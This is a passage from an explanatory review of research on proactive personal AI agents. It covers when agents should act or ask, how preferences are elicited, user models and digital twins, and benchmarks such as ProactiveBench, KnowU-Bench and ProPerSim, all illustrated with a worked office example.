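Two groups studied this kind of data on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can tell from a single post whether an agent acted on its own or followed its owner's private instructions, because an owner could have ordered any post. They also trained a model to predict which posts agents would upvote. It ranked pairs of posts correctly 64.0% of the time when it learned from agents with well-established accounts, and 58.6% when agents with poorly established accounts supplied half of the data, compared with 50% for guessing.

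*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tested nine ways of predicting which Moltbook forums an agent would join next. Recommending the most popular forums worked better than matrix factorization, and looking at which forums tended to share members worked best. The agents' descriptions of their own personalities didn't improve the predictions.

Moltbook agents weren't shopping or sorting mail for anyone, so these results may not carry over to personal agents. Still, a proactive agent should keep its own actions out of the record it learns from. If it opens each of the supplier's messages for the operations lead and later counts those openings as hers, it will conclude that she is very interested in the supplier. The agent can use its own log to avoid this mistake, but an outside service doesn't have that log.

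### Rare events leave almost no trace

The operations lead opens the agency's newsletter 50 times a year and a renewal notice once. A system that learns from clicks gets 50 times as many examples of the newsletter, and the clicks don't show that the renewal involves $6,000.

Even a long record without a loss is weak evidence that notices are safe to ignore when a mistake is expensive. Suppose her agent has ignored 100 notices from suppliers without any loss. If each notice had a 3% chance of costing her $6,000, a run of 100 without a loss would still happen about one time in twenty. So the agent can't confidently rule out an average loss of $180 per notice. At two notices a month, collecting that record would also take more than four years. For the newsletter, a few weeks of data are enough, and a mistake does almost no harm.

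An agent could also learn from other people. Thousands of customers may have received the same supplier's notice, and their reactions could show that such notices often matter. If people agreed to share this data, it would help a new agent considerably, but it wouldn't reveal this operations lead's plan to cut seats.

An agent can also rely less on behaviour when the stakes are high. Abdollahpouri and colleagues at Spotify argue that delegating a decision to an agent works best when the user can state her preferences in advance, software can check the result, and little is at stake. Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions. The Spotify researchers expect recommenders that serve agents to need explicit goals and limits as well as records of behaviour, and *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) predicts the same shift.

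An instruction such as "tell me about any contract change that could cost more than $1,000" works the first time a case comes up, even if the agent has no clicks to learn from. But as with any preset rule, the operations lead would have to think of it herself unless the agent asked her.

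## What should an agent ask its user, and how much do the answers help?

The operations lead may never think to tell her agent about her plan to cut seats, but she could describe it in a few seconds if the agent asked. Researchers use the term preference elicitation for learning what someone wants by asking well-chosen questions. Every question takes some of her attention, so the agent must choose which ones to ask. It can treat this as another decision under uncertainty, giving a probability to each set of utilities she might have. It then asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its later decisions enough to justify the attention the question takes.

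### What one question is worth

Suppose a project manager joins the agency, and her new agent is 85% sure that she wants to attend each meeting she is invited to. It doesn't know how much a wrong acceptance would harm her. The harm could be 40, as for the account manager, or 4, as for the designer, and the agent considers both equally likely. These are its options, with their value per invitation:

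| Policy | If she is like the account manager | If she is like the designer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every invitation | 2.5 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Ask about every invitation | 6.65 | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| Find out which she is like, then do what suits her | 6.65 | 7.9 | 7.275 |

As long as the agent can't tell which colleague she resembles, it should ask her about every invitation, which gives an average value of 6.65. Knowing which one she resembles would raise the average to 7.275, so the value of information is 0.625 per invitation. The agent could find out by asking, "If I accepted a meeting and you had to back out, would that cause you trouble?" If answering takes 5 units of her attention, the agent makes up for that after eight invitations.

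Her answer helps only if she is like the designer, because the agent can then stop asking her about invitations. If she is like the account manager, the agent carries on as before.

The question is also useless if the agent is less than 60% or more than 95% sure that she wants to attend, because it should then treat her the same way whichever colleague she resembles. Tang and colleagues give a general rule that a question has no positive information value if the answer changes neither what the agent believes, nor what it may do, nor how good its options are. They allow that such a question may still be worth asking out of politeness.

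A good question therefore bears on many later decisions. "Do you want to go to this meeting?" settles one invitation, while the question about backing out affects every invitation for as long as she has the job. The agent can also make that question less of a burden by adding it when it asks about the next invitation, which it will do anyway. If the added question burdens her by only 1 unit, two invitations are enough to make up for it.

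### Finding the best next question

Real users differ in more ways than one, so an agent has many possible questions to choose from. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied the choice of whether to test for Down's syndrome in early pregnancy. The two tests then available raised the risk of miscarriage. Whether a woman should have one depends on how she feels about each possible outcome, and their model contained 108 outcomes. Doctors often avoided the problem by recommending testing to every woman over 35.

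The traditional way to measure someone's utilities is to offer her imaginary gambles. She chooses between getting one outcome for sure and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with some probability and otherwise the worst. The interviewer varies the probability until she switches her choice, then starts again with another outcome. For a large problem this can take hours.

Chajewska and colleagues instead start from the utilities of other women, which give a probability distribution for a new patient. Their program then repeats four steps:

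1. It finds the best plan for her, given what it currently believes about her utilities.
2. It estimates how much she would lose, on average, if it recommended that plan now. If the loss is small enough, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it asks the question about a gamble that has the highest value of information.
4. It updates the distribution with her answer.

The program doesn't need her exact utilities, so it may ask about a single probability for one outcome and then move to another outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable probability to ask about is always one at which two plans are equally good. In the meeting example, accepting and asking are equally good when the harm of a wrong acceptance is about 12. The agent could ask the project manager, "Would you let me accept meetings without checking if you had to back out of three in every twenty?" If she says yes, the harm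 is below 12 and the agent should accept.

They tested the program on the utilities of 51 pregnant women, each time learning the distribution from four fifths of them and testing it on the rest. The program stopped after an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the age they assumed for the women. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The worst single loss was 0.28, which is a lot in a decision like this. A stricter stopping rule reduced the worst loss to 0.087 but needed an average of 5.9 to 9 questions.

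This is impressive for a problem with 108 outcomes, though the women had given their utilities for an earlier study, so the test didn't include anyone who was tired or contradicted herself. The program also knew how people similar to them felt. A personal agent would need comparable information, and its starting assumptions matter. If nine in ten people are like the account manager, it takes 40 invitations for the benefit of asking about backing out to make up for the trouble of asking.

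### Questions that only help together

Choosing one question at a time can go wrong. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six items arranged in a ring. Two neighbouring items are worth about 0.95 each to the user, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each. The system can choose any pair of neighbours, from which the user gets one item at random, or a safe alternative worth about 0.75.

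Suppose the system asks whether she likes a particular item, and she says yes. The other item she likes must be on one side of it or the other, so choosing a pair now is worth 0.725 on average, slightly less than the safe alternative's 0.75. If she says no, the pairs are worth even less on average. No single answer changes the decision, so a system that evaluates questions one at a time asks nothing and takes the safe alternative. But after a "yes", one more question identifies the right pair, which is worth 0.95.

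An agent could easily get into this position with the supplier's notice. To draft a useful cancellation, it may need to know both that the operations lead still wants fewer seats and which ten colleagues can do without one.

Boutilier's solution is to plan whole sequences of questions, with a penalty for each question. These plans are hard to compute exactly, so his program approximated them. It generally asked few questions, but often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones.

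His model also allows for wrong answers, which make questions less valuable. If the project manager's answer about backing out is right 90% of the time, the agent's average rises only to about 7.0 instead of 7.275, and it takes 14 invitations for the gain to make up for asking the question. If her answer is right less than 77% of the time, it doesn't help, because the agent should keep asking about every invitation whatever she says.

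Users might give some wrong answers on purpose. Boutilier points out that a user might want to conceal her utilities if a system learns them to predict what she will buy and increase its own profit. An agent whose operator earns money from her purchases may get less honest answers about her budget.

All of this assumes that the agent can put probabilities on the user's utilities. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, instead choose questions to reduce regret, the most that the user could lose because the system chose before knowing her utilities. In the meeting example, accepting could lose the project manager up to 4.15 compared with the best option for her, while asking could lose her at most 1.25. If the agent is 90% sure that she is like the designer, it should accept if it is maximizing expected utility, but should still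 ask her if it is minimizing the largest possible regret. This cautious rule suits a new agent with no reliable idea of what its users are like, but it becomes tiresome if the agent still follows it after learning more about them.

### The calendar assistants of the CALO project

CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) was a large research project funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, it led to several spin-outs, including Siri. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) describes how CALO's calendar assistant, PTIME, combined questions with learning from behaviour.

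An early version of the scheduling assistant learned which days and times a user preferred from the schedules she picked. That was enough when several times were free, but people need more help when nothing fits. Suppose Alice wants 90 minutes with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon, but the three share no such slot. She might prefer an hour that afternoon or the full 90 minutes in the morning. Berry and colleagues interviewed managers, administrators and researchers at their own institute and found that people considered much the same factors but weighed them quite differently.

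PTIME judged possible meetings by seven criteria, including the time, the length, who could attend and whether the meeting overlapped with something else. It needed 28 numbers, one for the importance of each criterion and one for how each pair of criteria interacted. Few people could supply these directly, so the user sorted the criteria into four groups by importance, and the software worked out numbers that fitted her answers.

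After that, PTIME learned from her choices. It showed her the schedules it rated highest, along with some quite different ones in case it had misjudged her. It scored each schedule by a weighted average of her stated preferences and those it had learned, and gradually shifted the weight to the learned ones. Relying more on stated preferences at first makes sense because a new agent has no behaviour to learn from, and people are least patient with bad suggestions when they have just started using it.

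People's stated preferences were only weakly correlated with their "true" ones, and Berry and colleagues couldn't show that a model built from a user's answers was better than a random one. The learning worked in simulations, but the study had too few users and too little data to show that it worked for real people.

Users were satisfied anyway, since one of the first three schedules was usually acceptable. Berry and colleagues suspect that people often took the first acceptable schedule instead of looking for the best. If so, even a perfect model of a user's preferences would hardly have changed the schedule she chose, and asking about those preferences had little value. The result may therefore reflect the nature of ordinary meetings more than the value of elicitation in general. A personal agent should save its questions for decisions where the second-best option is much worse than the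 best.

Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, draws a similar lesson from the project. The researchers had focused on measuring whether PTIME learned, mostly in controlled tests that imitated real use, and had given too little attention to whether it was useful.

PTIME mainly worked on meetings that its user had asked it to arrange. For unrequested help, *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2007) proposed a separate layer of reasoning that looks for potentially helpful actions and determines when they are appropriate. This layer has to weigh the same stakes as PTIME, but without a request to show that the user cares about the task.

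### When a language model writes the questions

In all these systems, researchers had to decide beforehand what a question could be about, whereas a language model can ask about anything. PTIME, for example, could learn that Alice preferred mornings, but not that she avoided a particular client, unless somebody had made that a criterion.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a model interviewed people about their preferences, such as which articles they would like to read, and then predicted their judgements on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people had written themselves or examples they had labelled. People also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

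A language model doesn't necessarily pick the most valuable question. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) therefore used a language model to suggest which features might matter and to word the questions, and a statistical method to track uncertainty about the user's preferences and choose what to ask. In their user studies, this combination did better than either approach alone.

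More recent work shows why the division still makes sense. Without extra training or reasoning, the small models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested usually failed to identify a missing cost. A model can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed, and even one that notices the gap needs to know how much the user's attention is worth before it can decide whether to ask.

A personal agent could use a language model to list what it doesn't know about the supplier's notice, such as whether the operations lead still wants to cut seats, who approves the budget and whether the supplier would negotiate. Ordinary code could then compare what each answer would change. The list is the weak point, because any question the model leaves off it won't be compared or asked.

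### Questions or standing instructions?

The user can also write down what she wants in advance. CALO's users could tell it to get permission before scheduling a meeting after five, or to leave the choice of flights to them. The user can give an instruction like this without being interrupted, and it applies to every later case that fits. She can also reread and correct it, which is much harder with a probability distribution over her utilities.

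The drawback is that she has to do the work before she sees any benefit. Berry and colleagues cite research in which people were reluctant to tell a scheduling system all their preferences unless it was easy and they were persuaded it would help, or their employer made them. Forms can also produce bad answers, because people feel obliged to fill in any field they see. An agent that asks a new user forty questions on the first day will probably get some answers she made up just to finish.

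Questions are better at finding preferences a user wouldn't have thought to write down, while instructions are better for those she already knows and feels strongly about, such as never accepting a meeting during the school run. Without that instruction, an agent might learn the rule only by breaking it. An agent can also combine the two by using a question to propose an instruction. After the designer has said yes to several meetings where he only sits in, it can ask, "Shall I accept these without asking?" He then has to judge a rule based on real examples instead of inventing one. PrefMiner proposed its rules for blocking notifications in much the same way.

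### Do people know what they want before someone asks?

There is good reason to doubt the theory's assumption that the user already has utilities and that questions reveal them. Chajewska and colleagues note that different ways of asking produce very different results for the same person, and that even the order in which an interviewer varies the probabilities affects the final figure. Berry and colleagues say that elicitation can even create preferences. If the account manager has never considered how much she minds backing out on a client, she may make up an answer on the spot, and the agent's wording may influence it. "Would it be a serious problem if you let a client down?" will probably get a different answer from "Could you move a meeting if you had to?"

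This is a strong objection to treating her answer as a measurement, but a weaker one to treating it as evidence that may be wrong, since Boutilier's model already allows for errors. The agent also rarely needs a precise figure. People answer most reliably when a choice isn't close, and the questions chosen by Chajewska and colleagues' program were usually far from the point where a woman would have been indifferent. Someone who can't say whether backing out is 30 or 50 times as bad as a small annoyance can still say it is worse than being asked about a meeting.

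A preference can still be useful to the agent even if a question helped to form it. If the operations lead has never thought about automatic renewals, a question about a real notice with a price and a date may lead her to a view that she keeps. The agent can check whether she has kept it by asking about a similar case in different words some weeks later. If her answer changes and nothing else has, the agent should give the preference little weight.

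People also can't foresee every exception to their own rules. The designer tells his agent to accept every meeting he only has to sit in on, forgetting that the client sometimes asks whoever is in the room to present. Suppose this applies to one invitation in twenty, and the agent can't tell which. If wrongly accepting one of these does a harm of 40 instead of 4, his rule is still worth an average of 7.63 per invitation, compared with 6.65 for asking him every time. He should keep the rule despite the occasional mistake.

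If the harm in those cases is 1,000, the rule is worth only 0.43, and the agent should go back to asking. Following the rule and asking are equally good when the harm is about 170. So an imperfect instruction is good enough when the worst exception would be embarrassing, but it is dangerous when the exception is rare and ruinous, which is the kind its author is least likely to have met. The designer can't list his exceptions in advance, but he can usually say how bad the worst one could be, and the agent can ask him that before it starts to follow the rule.

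## Can language models learn what matters to a particular person?

The designer would probably prefer an agent that knew him well enough not to ask. Such an agent seems possible because language models can read everything a user writes and describe her in plain words. But the description can be convincing even if nothing in it is specific to her.

### What counts as learning a person?

Suppose the agency's newsletter goes to all 40 employees and 38 ignore it. A program that predicts "ignore" for everyone is right 95% of the time without using any information about individual employees. Predicting that each person will repeat their last choice is even more accurate, since the copywriter who opened the last issue will open the next one too. But this method fails for the supplier's notice, because no earlier notice moved a renewal date while the operations lead was planning to cut seats.

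A model has therefore learned an individual only if it beats two simple predictions on new cases:

- what the average person would choose
- what this user chose last time, or in the most similar earlier case

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) provides a way to measure this. Suppose everyone at the agency rates how much the supplier's notice matters to them, from 0 to 100. The average is 20, and the operations lead answers 80. Of the 60-point difference, 10 points might be there because she rates everything higher than her colleagues do, 45 because this particular notice matters more to her, and 5 by chance. The chance portion would disappear if somebody asked her again a month later.

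An agent that learned only the first 10 points would know that she likes to be kept informed, but it would need the 45 points to know that the notice matters more to her than the rest of her mail.

### Building a user model from activity records

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe software that builds a written model of its user by watching her screen. It works in five steps:

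1. Observe. The software takes screenshots while she works, and a vision model turns them into a written record of what she sees and does.
2. Filter. It drops anything she probably wouldn't want it to keep, such as a bank password.
3. Propose. A language model writes statements about her. Each has a reason, a confidence from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date.
4. Retrieve. The software looks for related statements it already has.
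5. Revise. The language model rewrites the old statements to fit the new evidence and raises or lowers their confidence.

If the operations lead sorted the list of software accounts by last login, the model might write "She is looking for unused seats", with a confidence of 5. If she emailed the finance lead about savings a week later, it might revise this to "She plans to cut seats before the renewal", with a confidence of 9. An agent could then infer why the supplier's notice matters to her even though she never told it about the plan, whereas a system that learns only from opens and replies could not.

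Shaikh and colleagues first tested the method on email. Eighteen people each ran their last 200 messages through it and judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% as correct, including all of those to which the method had assigned the highest confidence. In one case, the software treated a phishing email as evidence of the user's own interests, so strangers can affect a user model by sending email.

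Shaikh and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a confidence of 0.8 in a true statement scores 0.04. The software scored 0.17, which they describe as well calibrated. But giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, so the individual confidence levels improved the score only slightly.

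In a later trial that used screenshots, 79% of the statements were correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 the software would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which Shaikh and colleagues prefer to too much. An agent that used these confidence levels in Horvitz's rule would ask or stay silent when it should act. Its developer could correct the levels by checking how often statements at each one turn out to be true.

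The 76% also needs to be compared with how often the statements would be true of an average person. Shaikh and colleagues compared the full system only with two simpler versions of itself, which were about as accurate, although people preferred the full system's statements. The researchers recognise that a system can be accurate by writing obvious things. One participant marked as correct a statement that they were aware of the risks of investing, which is true of most adults. Another recommended the statements as a replacement for "asking for zodiac signs", but many readers also find horoscopes accurate. A simple check would be to show each participant some statements written about other participants and count how many they accept.

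The screenshot trial tested Gumbo, a proactive assistant built on these user models. Five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, ran it for five days. Gumbo only observed on the first day, then began making suggestions. The participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two of the five wanted to keep using it.

Gumbo's best suggestions depended on details specific to the user. For one participant, it planned a move across the country using the budget, moving date and roommate's identity it had picked up from conversations that were half in another language. Another participant enjoyed planning travel, so Gumbo offered a few honeymoon ideas instead of a finished plan. These cases are good evidence that a model can use personal facts, but they don't show how often it picks the right ones. Many of the weaker suggestions concerned things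 the user was already doing or had finished.

*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a newer desktop assistant that condenses detailed rules about one user's behaviour into a short account of her aims and when she wants help. The model is instructed not to treat a recurring app or task as a preference. This is sensible, because someone may hate the accounting program she opens every day.

A user model can also be accurate about everything it contains and still lack the fact that matters. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent's confidence can be well calibrated within an incomplete picture of the task. If the operations lead made her plan in a meeting and never typed it, the software has no statement about the plan to which it could assign low confidence.

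### Digital twins

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict an individual's survey answers. They interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, then had a model use each interview to answer as that person. The model matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. According to *InterviewSim*, using the interviews worked significantly better than giving the model only demographic details.

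Giving everybody the average answer can also score well on this kind of measure, so the 85% doesn't by itself show that the models are close to perfect copies. Ahn and colleagues checked this on Twin-2K-500, a later collection of answers from about 2,000 people. Digital twins, which are language models that answer as a particular person, reached 89.0% of people's accuracy at repeating their own answers, while giving everybody the average answer reached 92.6%.

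Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the twins on new questions. They ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and news, with 1,784 people from the same collection. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when its person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%.

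| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The demographic facts and hundreds of other answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random guesses were 62.9% accurate. Adding hundreds of a person's answers to their age, income, politics and other demographic facts did not make the model significantly more accurate. It did make the model slightly better at telling people apart, which the correlation measures. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means the model can tell which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

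Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's, and that they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Stronger models released since then may do better.

Ahn and colleagues reanalysed these results along with three other datasets. In all four, the average answer was a more accurate prediction than the language model's, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The twins did contain some personal information, since the share of individual differences they explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing when the researchers swapped the predictions between people.

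People in the Twin-2K-500 dataset answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could separate lasting differences between people from chance. About 61% of the variation in people's answers to the same question was lasting. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and the other 55 were specific to the question. The twins captured about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the question-specific part.

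So the twins did worse than both simple predictions. This is a strong reason for a personal agent to keep a good record of what its user has already decided, and to check that record before asking a model to guess.

The result also shows why the test has to use new cases. One model, trained on the answers from 170 studies, explained 7.6% of individual differences in those studies but only 0.7% in 40 studies it hadn't seen. An ordinary GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't trained on any of these studies, explained 1.8% in the 40 new ones.

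A personal agent may do better than the twins because it can read things that bear directly on the decision. An email about unused seats, for example, is probably more useful for judging the supplier's notice than 279 answers to personality questions. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins captured about a quarter of the question-specific differences, but on most other questions they captured less than 1%. The twins' records included political views, so they may have held more relevant information about policies, though Ahn and colleagues can't rule out that the model failed to use the information it had on other subjects.

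The records also contained more information than the twins extracted. A standard statistical method, ridge regression, explained 9.0% of individual differences in the 19 new studies, about twice as much as the best twins did. It had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. Developers could give an agent a similar advantage if users agreed to share their data.

### Personal assistance on phones and in simulated homes

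The word "personalisation" covers several abilities. An agent may need to recall that the designer asked for no meetings on Fridays, predict that he would decline a Thursday evening meeting, or estimate how much trouble accepting one by mistake would cause him. An agent can be good at any one of these and bad at the others.

Even recall is unreliable. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, models often confused proposals the user had accepted with ones she had ignored. Most tests of personal assistants measure recall and prediction together, because the agent has to use a history to decide what the user would want.

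*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used real phone records from 91 people over two months. An agent sees the first 80% of each person's records, and the test cases come from the rest. In one task, the instructions leave out details that the earlier records could supply, such as which app the person uses for shopping.

On a measure that gives early steps more weight, an agent using the model Qwen3-VL scored 52.9 with complete instructions and 26.6 with vague ones. Showing it similar past records raised the score with vague instructions to 35.4. Lyu and colleagues then added a memory that groups similar records by both the request and the taps that followed, which raised the score to 42.3 and recovered about 60% of the points lost to missing details.

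In the other task, the agent gets no instruction and has to suggest what the person is about to do. The test included 215 moments when the person followed a routine and 100 when they needed no help. With the new memory, GPT-5.1 made a suggestion at 81% of the routine moments, but also at 49% of the others. Its combined score for catching routines and avoiding false alarms was 79.7%. A program that made a suggestion every time would have scored 81.1%, because routines made up two thirds of the cases.

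The people in the test were real, but annotators decided which of their actions were preferences or routines, mainly by how often the actions recurred. Lucca's study of one inbox showed that outsiders can badly misjudge which emails its owner thinks need a reply. Because the annotators favored recurring actions, copying the past is also often the right answer, so the test provides little evidence of how well models handle new cases.

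In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find out what they didn't know about a user. The agents worked on a simulated Android phone for four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. They could see a log of each user's past actions but not the written profile of the user's preferences. GPT-4o played the user and answered the agents' questions using that profile.

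Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the 11 models. When the instructions were explicit, it completed 94% of the easy tasks and 71% of the hard ones, but it completed only 44% of the tasks that depended on the user's preferences, such as "order lunch for me today". Its average score on the preference tasks was about 0.79 out of 1, so it often got most of the preferences right and missed one.

Chen and colleagues traced two thirds of the model's failures on these tasks to asking too few questions, and another 27% to satisfying only some of the preferences. The model rarely got a preference plainly wrong. Asking more questions was not enough on its own, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and did worse.

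A related test, *iPrefBench* (2026), separates facts that an agent can work out using the user's history from those it can learn only by asking, and scores whether the agent's questions were necessary. At the agency, for example, the operations lead's agent could look up which seats are idle, but it might have to ask whether she still wants to cut ten of them.

Invented users make such tests repeatable, but their preferences are easier to learn than those of real people. The grandmother in *KnowU-Bench* always has an answer ready because she has a written list of preferences. A real user may never have thought about the question, or may contradict what she said earlier.

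*ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could learn over time, again with simulated users. GPT-4o played 32 characters going about their day at home, while an assistant decided every two and a half minutes whether to recommend something. Another model rated each decision from 0 to 4, with one point each for fit with the character's preferences, frequency, timing, and communication and safety. The assistant trained on the ratings every night.

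The assistant's average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3 over 14 days. A version that saw its past recommendations but no ratings scored barely higher than one with no memory. Adding the ratings to the assistant's instructions helped a little, and training on them helped much more. Final scores ranged from about 2.5 for a character with complicated tastes and strict hours to 3.8 for one with simple tastes and regular habits.

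Much of the improvement came from making fewer recommendations. The assistant cut them from 24 an hour to about 6, and improved most on frequency, timing and communication. The preference score of the recommendations it did make rose only from 0.77 to 0.83. Almost anyone would prefer fewer interruptions, so the assistant may have learned mainly what people in general dislike. Kim and colleagues compared it with untrained assistants, but a comparison with one trained on the other 31 characters would show how much it had learned about this character.

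The assistant also learned from far more feedback than a real user would give. It produced two options at each decision and received a rating for both, or 48 ratings an hour, which is as many as the operations lead might give her agent in a year.

*SERUM* (2026) learns from 61 first-person videos of activities such as coding and cooking, rather than from ratings. It turns the first 60% of a video's frames into a map of what the person does and how often each action follows another, then uses the map to predict actions in the rest. The videos show actual behaviour, but predicting that someone will stir the pot after adding salt doesn't require knowing whether dinner matters to her.

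### Can a model estimate what a mistake would cost?

Gumbo needs an answer to this question before it shows a suggestion. It asks its language model to estimate the probability *p* that the user would value the suggestion. It also asks for three scores from 1 to 10: the benefit of helping, the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. It then applies a version of Horvitz's rule and shows the suggestion if *p* is above

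false alarm ÷ (false alarm + benefit + miss)

Suppose *p* is 0.3 for a suggestion about the supplier's notice, and the model scores a false alarm as 4. If the model has information on how much money is at stake, it might score the benefit and the miss as 8 each. The threshold is then 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, and Gumbo shows the suggestion. If the model classifies the notice as a routine change of date and scores them as 3 each, the threshold is 0.4, and Gumbo doesn't show it, even though *p* is still 0.3.

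The formula can also count the same loss twice. If the benefit of helping is saving the operations lead $6,000, and the cost of a miss is her losing that same $6,000, only one of them belongs in the sum. The first threshold would then be 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33, and Gumbo should stay silent in that case too. Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions sometimes got through, and limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute. They attributed the problem to the rule treating each suggestion separately, but double counting would have the same effect.

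Eighteen people judged the software's statements about them and five rated Gumbo's suggestions, but Shaikh and colleagues do not report comparing the cost scores with how bad those people thought a mistake would be for them. The other studies in this section don't make this comparison either, so none of the studies provides direct evidence that a language model can estimate how bad an error would be for a particular person.

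The scoring systems in *KnowU-Bench* and *ProPerSim* mostly don't account for how harmful a mistake is. In *KnowU-Bench*, an agent fails a task whether it orders the wrong lunch or messages the wrong person. In *ProPerSim*, a recommendation that breaches the user's privacy loses one point, the same as one that comes too often. An agent could therefore improve its score on either test while making its most harmful mistakes more often.

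The digital twins provide some indirect and discouraging evidence. Peng and colleagues found that twins rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive than the people they imitated did. The twins also tended to answer factual questions correctly when the people got them wrong. An agent with the same biases might underestimate how much its user would mind a leak of her data, or assume that she remembers a renewal date she has forgotten.

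A small study could test directly whether a model can learn what matters to a particular person. Researchers could ask 50 people to rate 40 items from their own inboxes by how bad it would be if an agent missed each one or handled it wrongly. A model that had read the rest of the inbox would then predict the ratings. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than both the average person's rating for that kind of item and the user's own rating of the most similar earlier item. The ratings would only be opinions about how much harm a mistake would do, but they would be much better than having no comparison.

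An agent can also run a small version of this test on its own user by showing its estimate with the suggestion, such as "I've assumed that missing this date would cost you about $6,000." The operations lead can correct a wrong figure in a few seconds, and the agent can store the correction for the next renewal.

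## How well do current agents judge when to step in?

Since 2024, researchers have built several benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well agents judge when to step in. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the earliest, ProactiveBench, in *Proactive Agent*. They recorded what people did on their computers while coding, writing and going about daily life, and had GPT-4o generate similar sequences of events. After each event, an agent could propose a task or stay silent.

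Lu and colleagues had three annotators vote on each of a sample of proposals, then trained a small model to imitate the majority and used it in place of the user. They also trained two small language models on 6,790 of the invented events and tested them on 233 real ones. The better one, based on Qwen2-7B, got an F1 score of 66.47%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o with 64.60%.

An F1 score combines precision, the share of the agent's suggestions that the user accepts, with recall, the share of her needs that the agent meets:

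F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The trained model never missed a need (100% recall), but the judge rejected half of its suggestions (49.78% precision). Training had reduced the share of rejected suggestions from 56% to 50%, but the model had hardly learned to stay silent. Its overall accuracy of 50.66% implies that it did so after only about 2% of events. An agent that made a suggestion after every event and was right half the time would get an F1 score of 66.7%.

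GPT-4o's score rose to 77.72% when it could make up to three suggestions at once, because the judge only had to accept one. A real user would have had to read every suggestion.

### Opposite faults, same score

Suppose an agent could step in at 100 moments during the operations lead's day, and she needs help at 12 of them. Here are two agents she might have:

| Agent | Suggestions | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
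|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 36 | 24 | 0 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 33% | 50% |

The two agents have equal F1 scores, though the eager one interrupts her needlessly all day and the cautious one misses two thirds of her problems. She should prefer the eager agent if a miss is more than three times as bad for her as a false alarm, and otherwise the cautious one. Horvitz's rule depends on that ratio, which the F1 score leaves out.

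Precision and recall also don't measure whether the agent acts too late or does too much. It might mention the supplier's notice on November 2, after the plan has renewed, or cancel ten seats when it should only have suggested canceling them. Some newer benchmarks therefore score timing and intervention depth separately.

### Can a small filter reduce false alarms?

*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a much smaller model in front of the language model. The smaller model represents the user's recent activity as a graph that links each event to the files, apps, web pages and searches it involved. If the operations lead opens her list of seats three times in a morning, the graph links all three events to the same file.

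The small model estimates the probability that the latest event warrants help and scores how relevant each linked item is. If the probability is at least 0.5, it calls the language model and passes on the relevant items. With this filter, the ProactiveBench scores of all 14 language models tested rose, by an average of 16.7 points. Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 15% to 57%, while its recall fell only from 99% to 97%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest F1 score, 79.9%.

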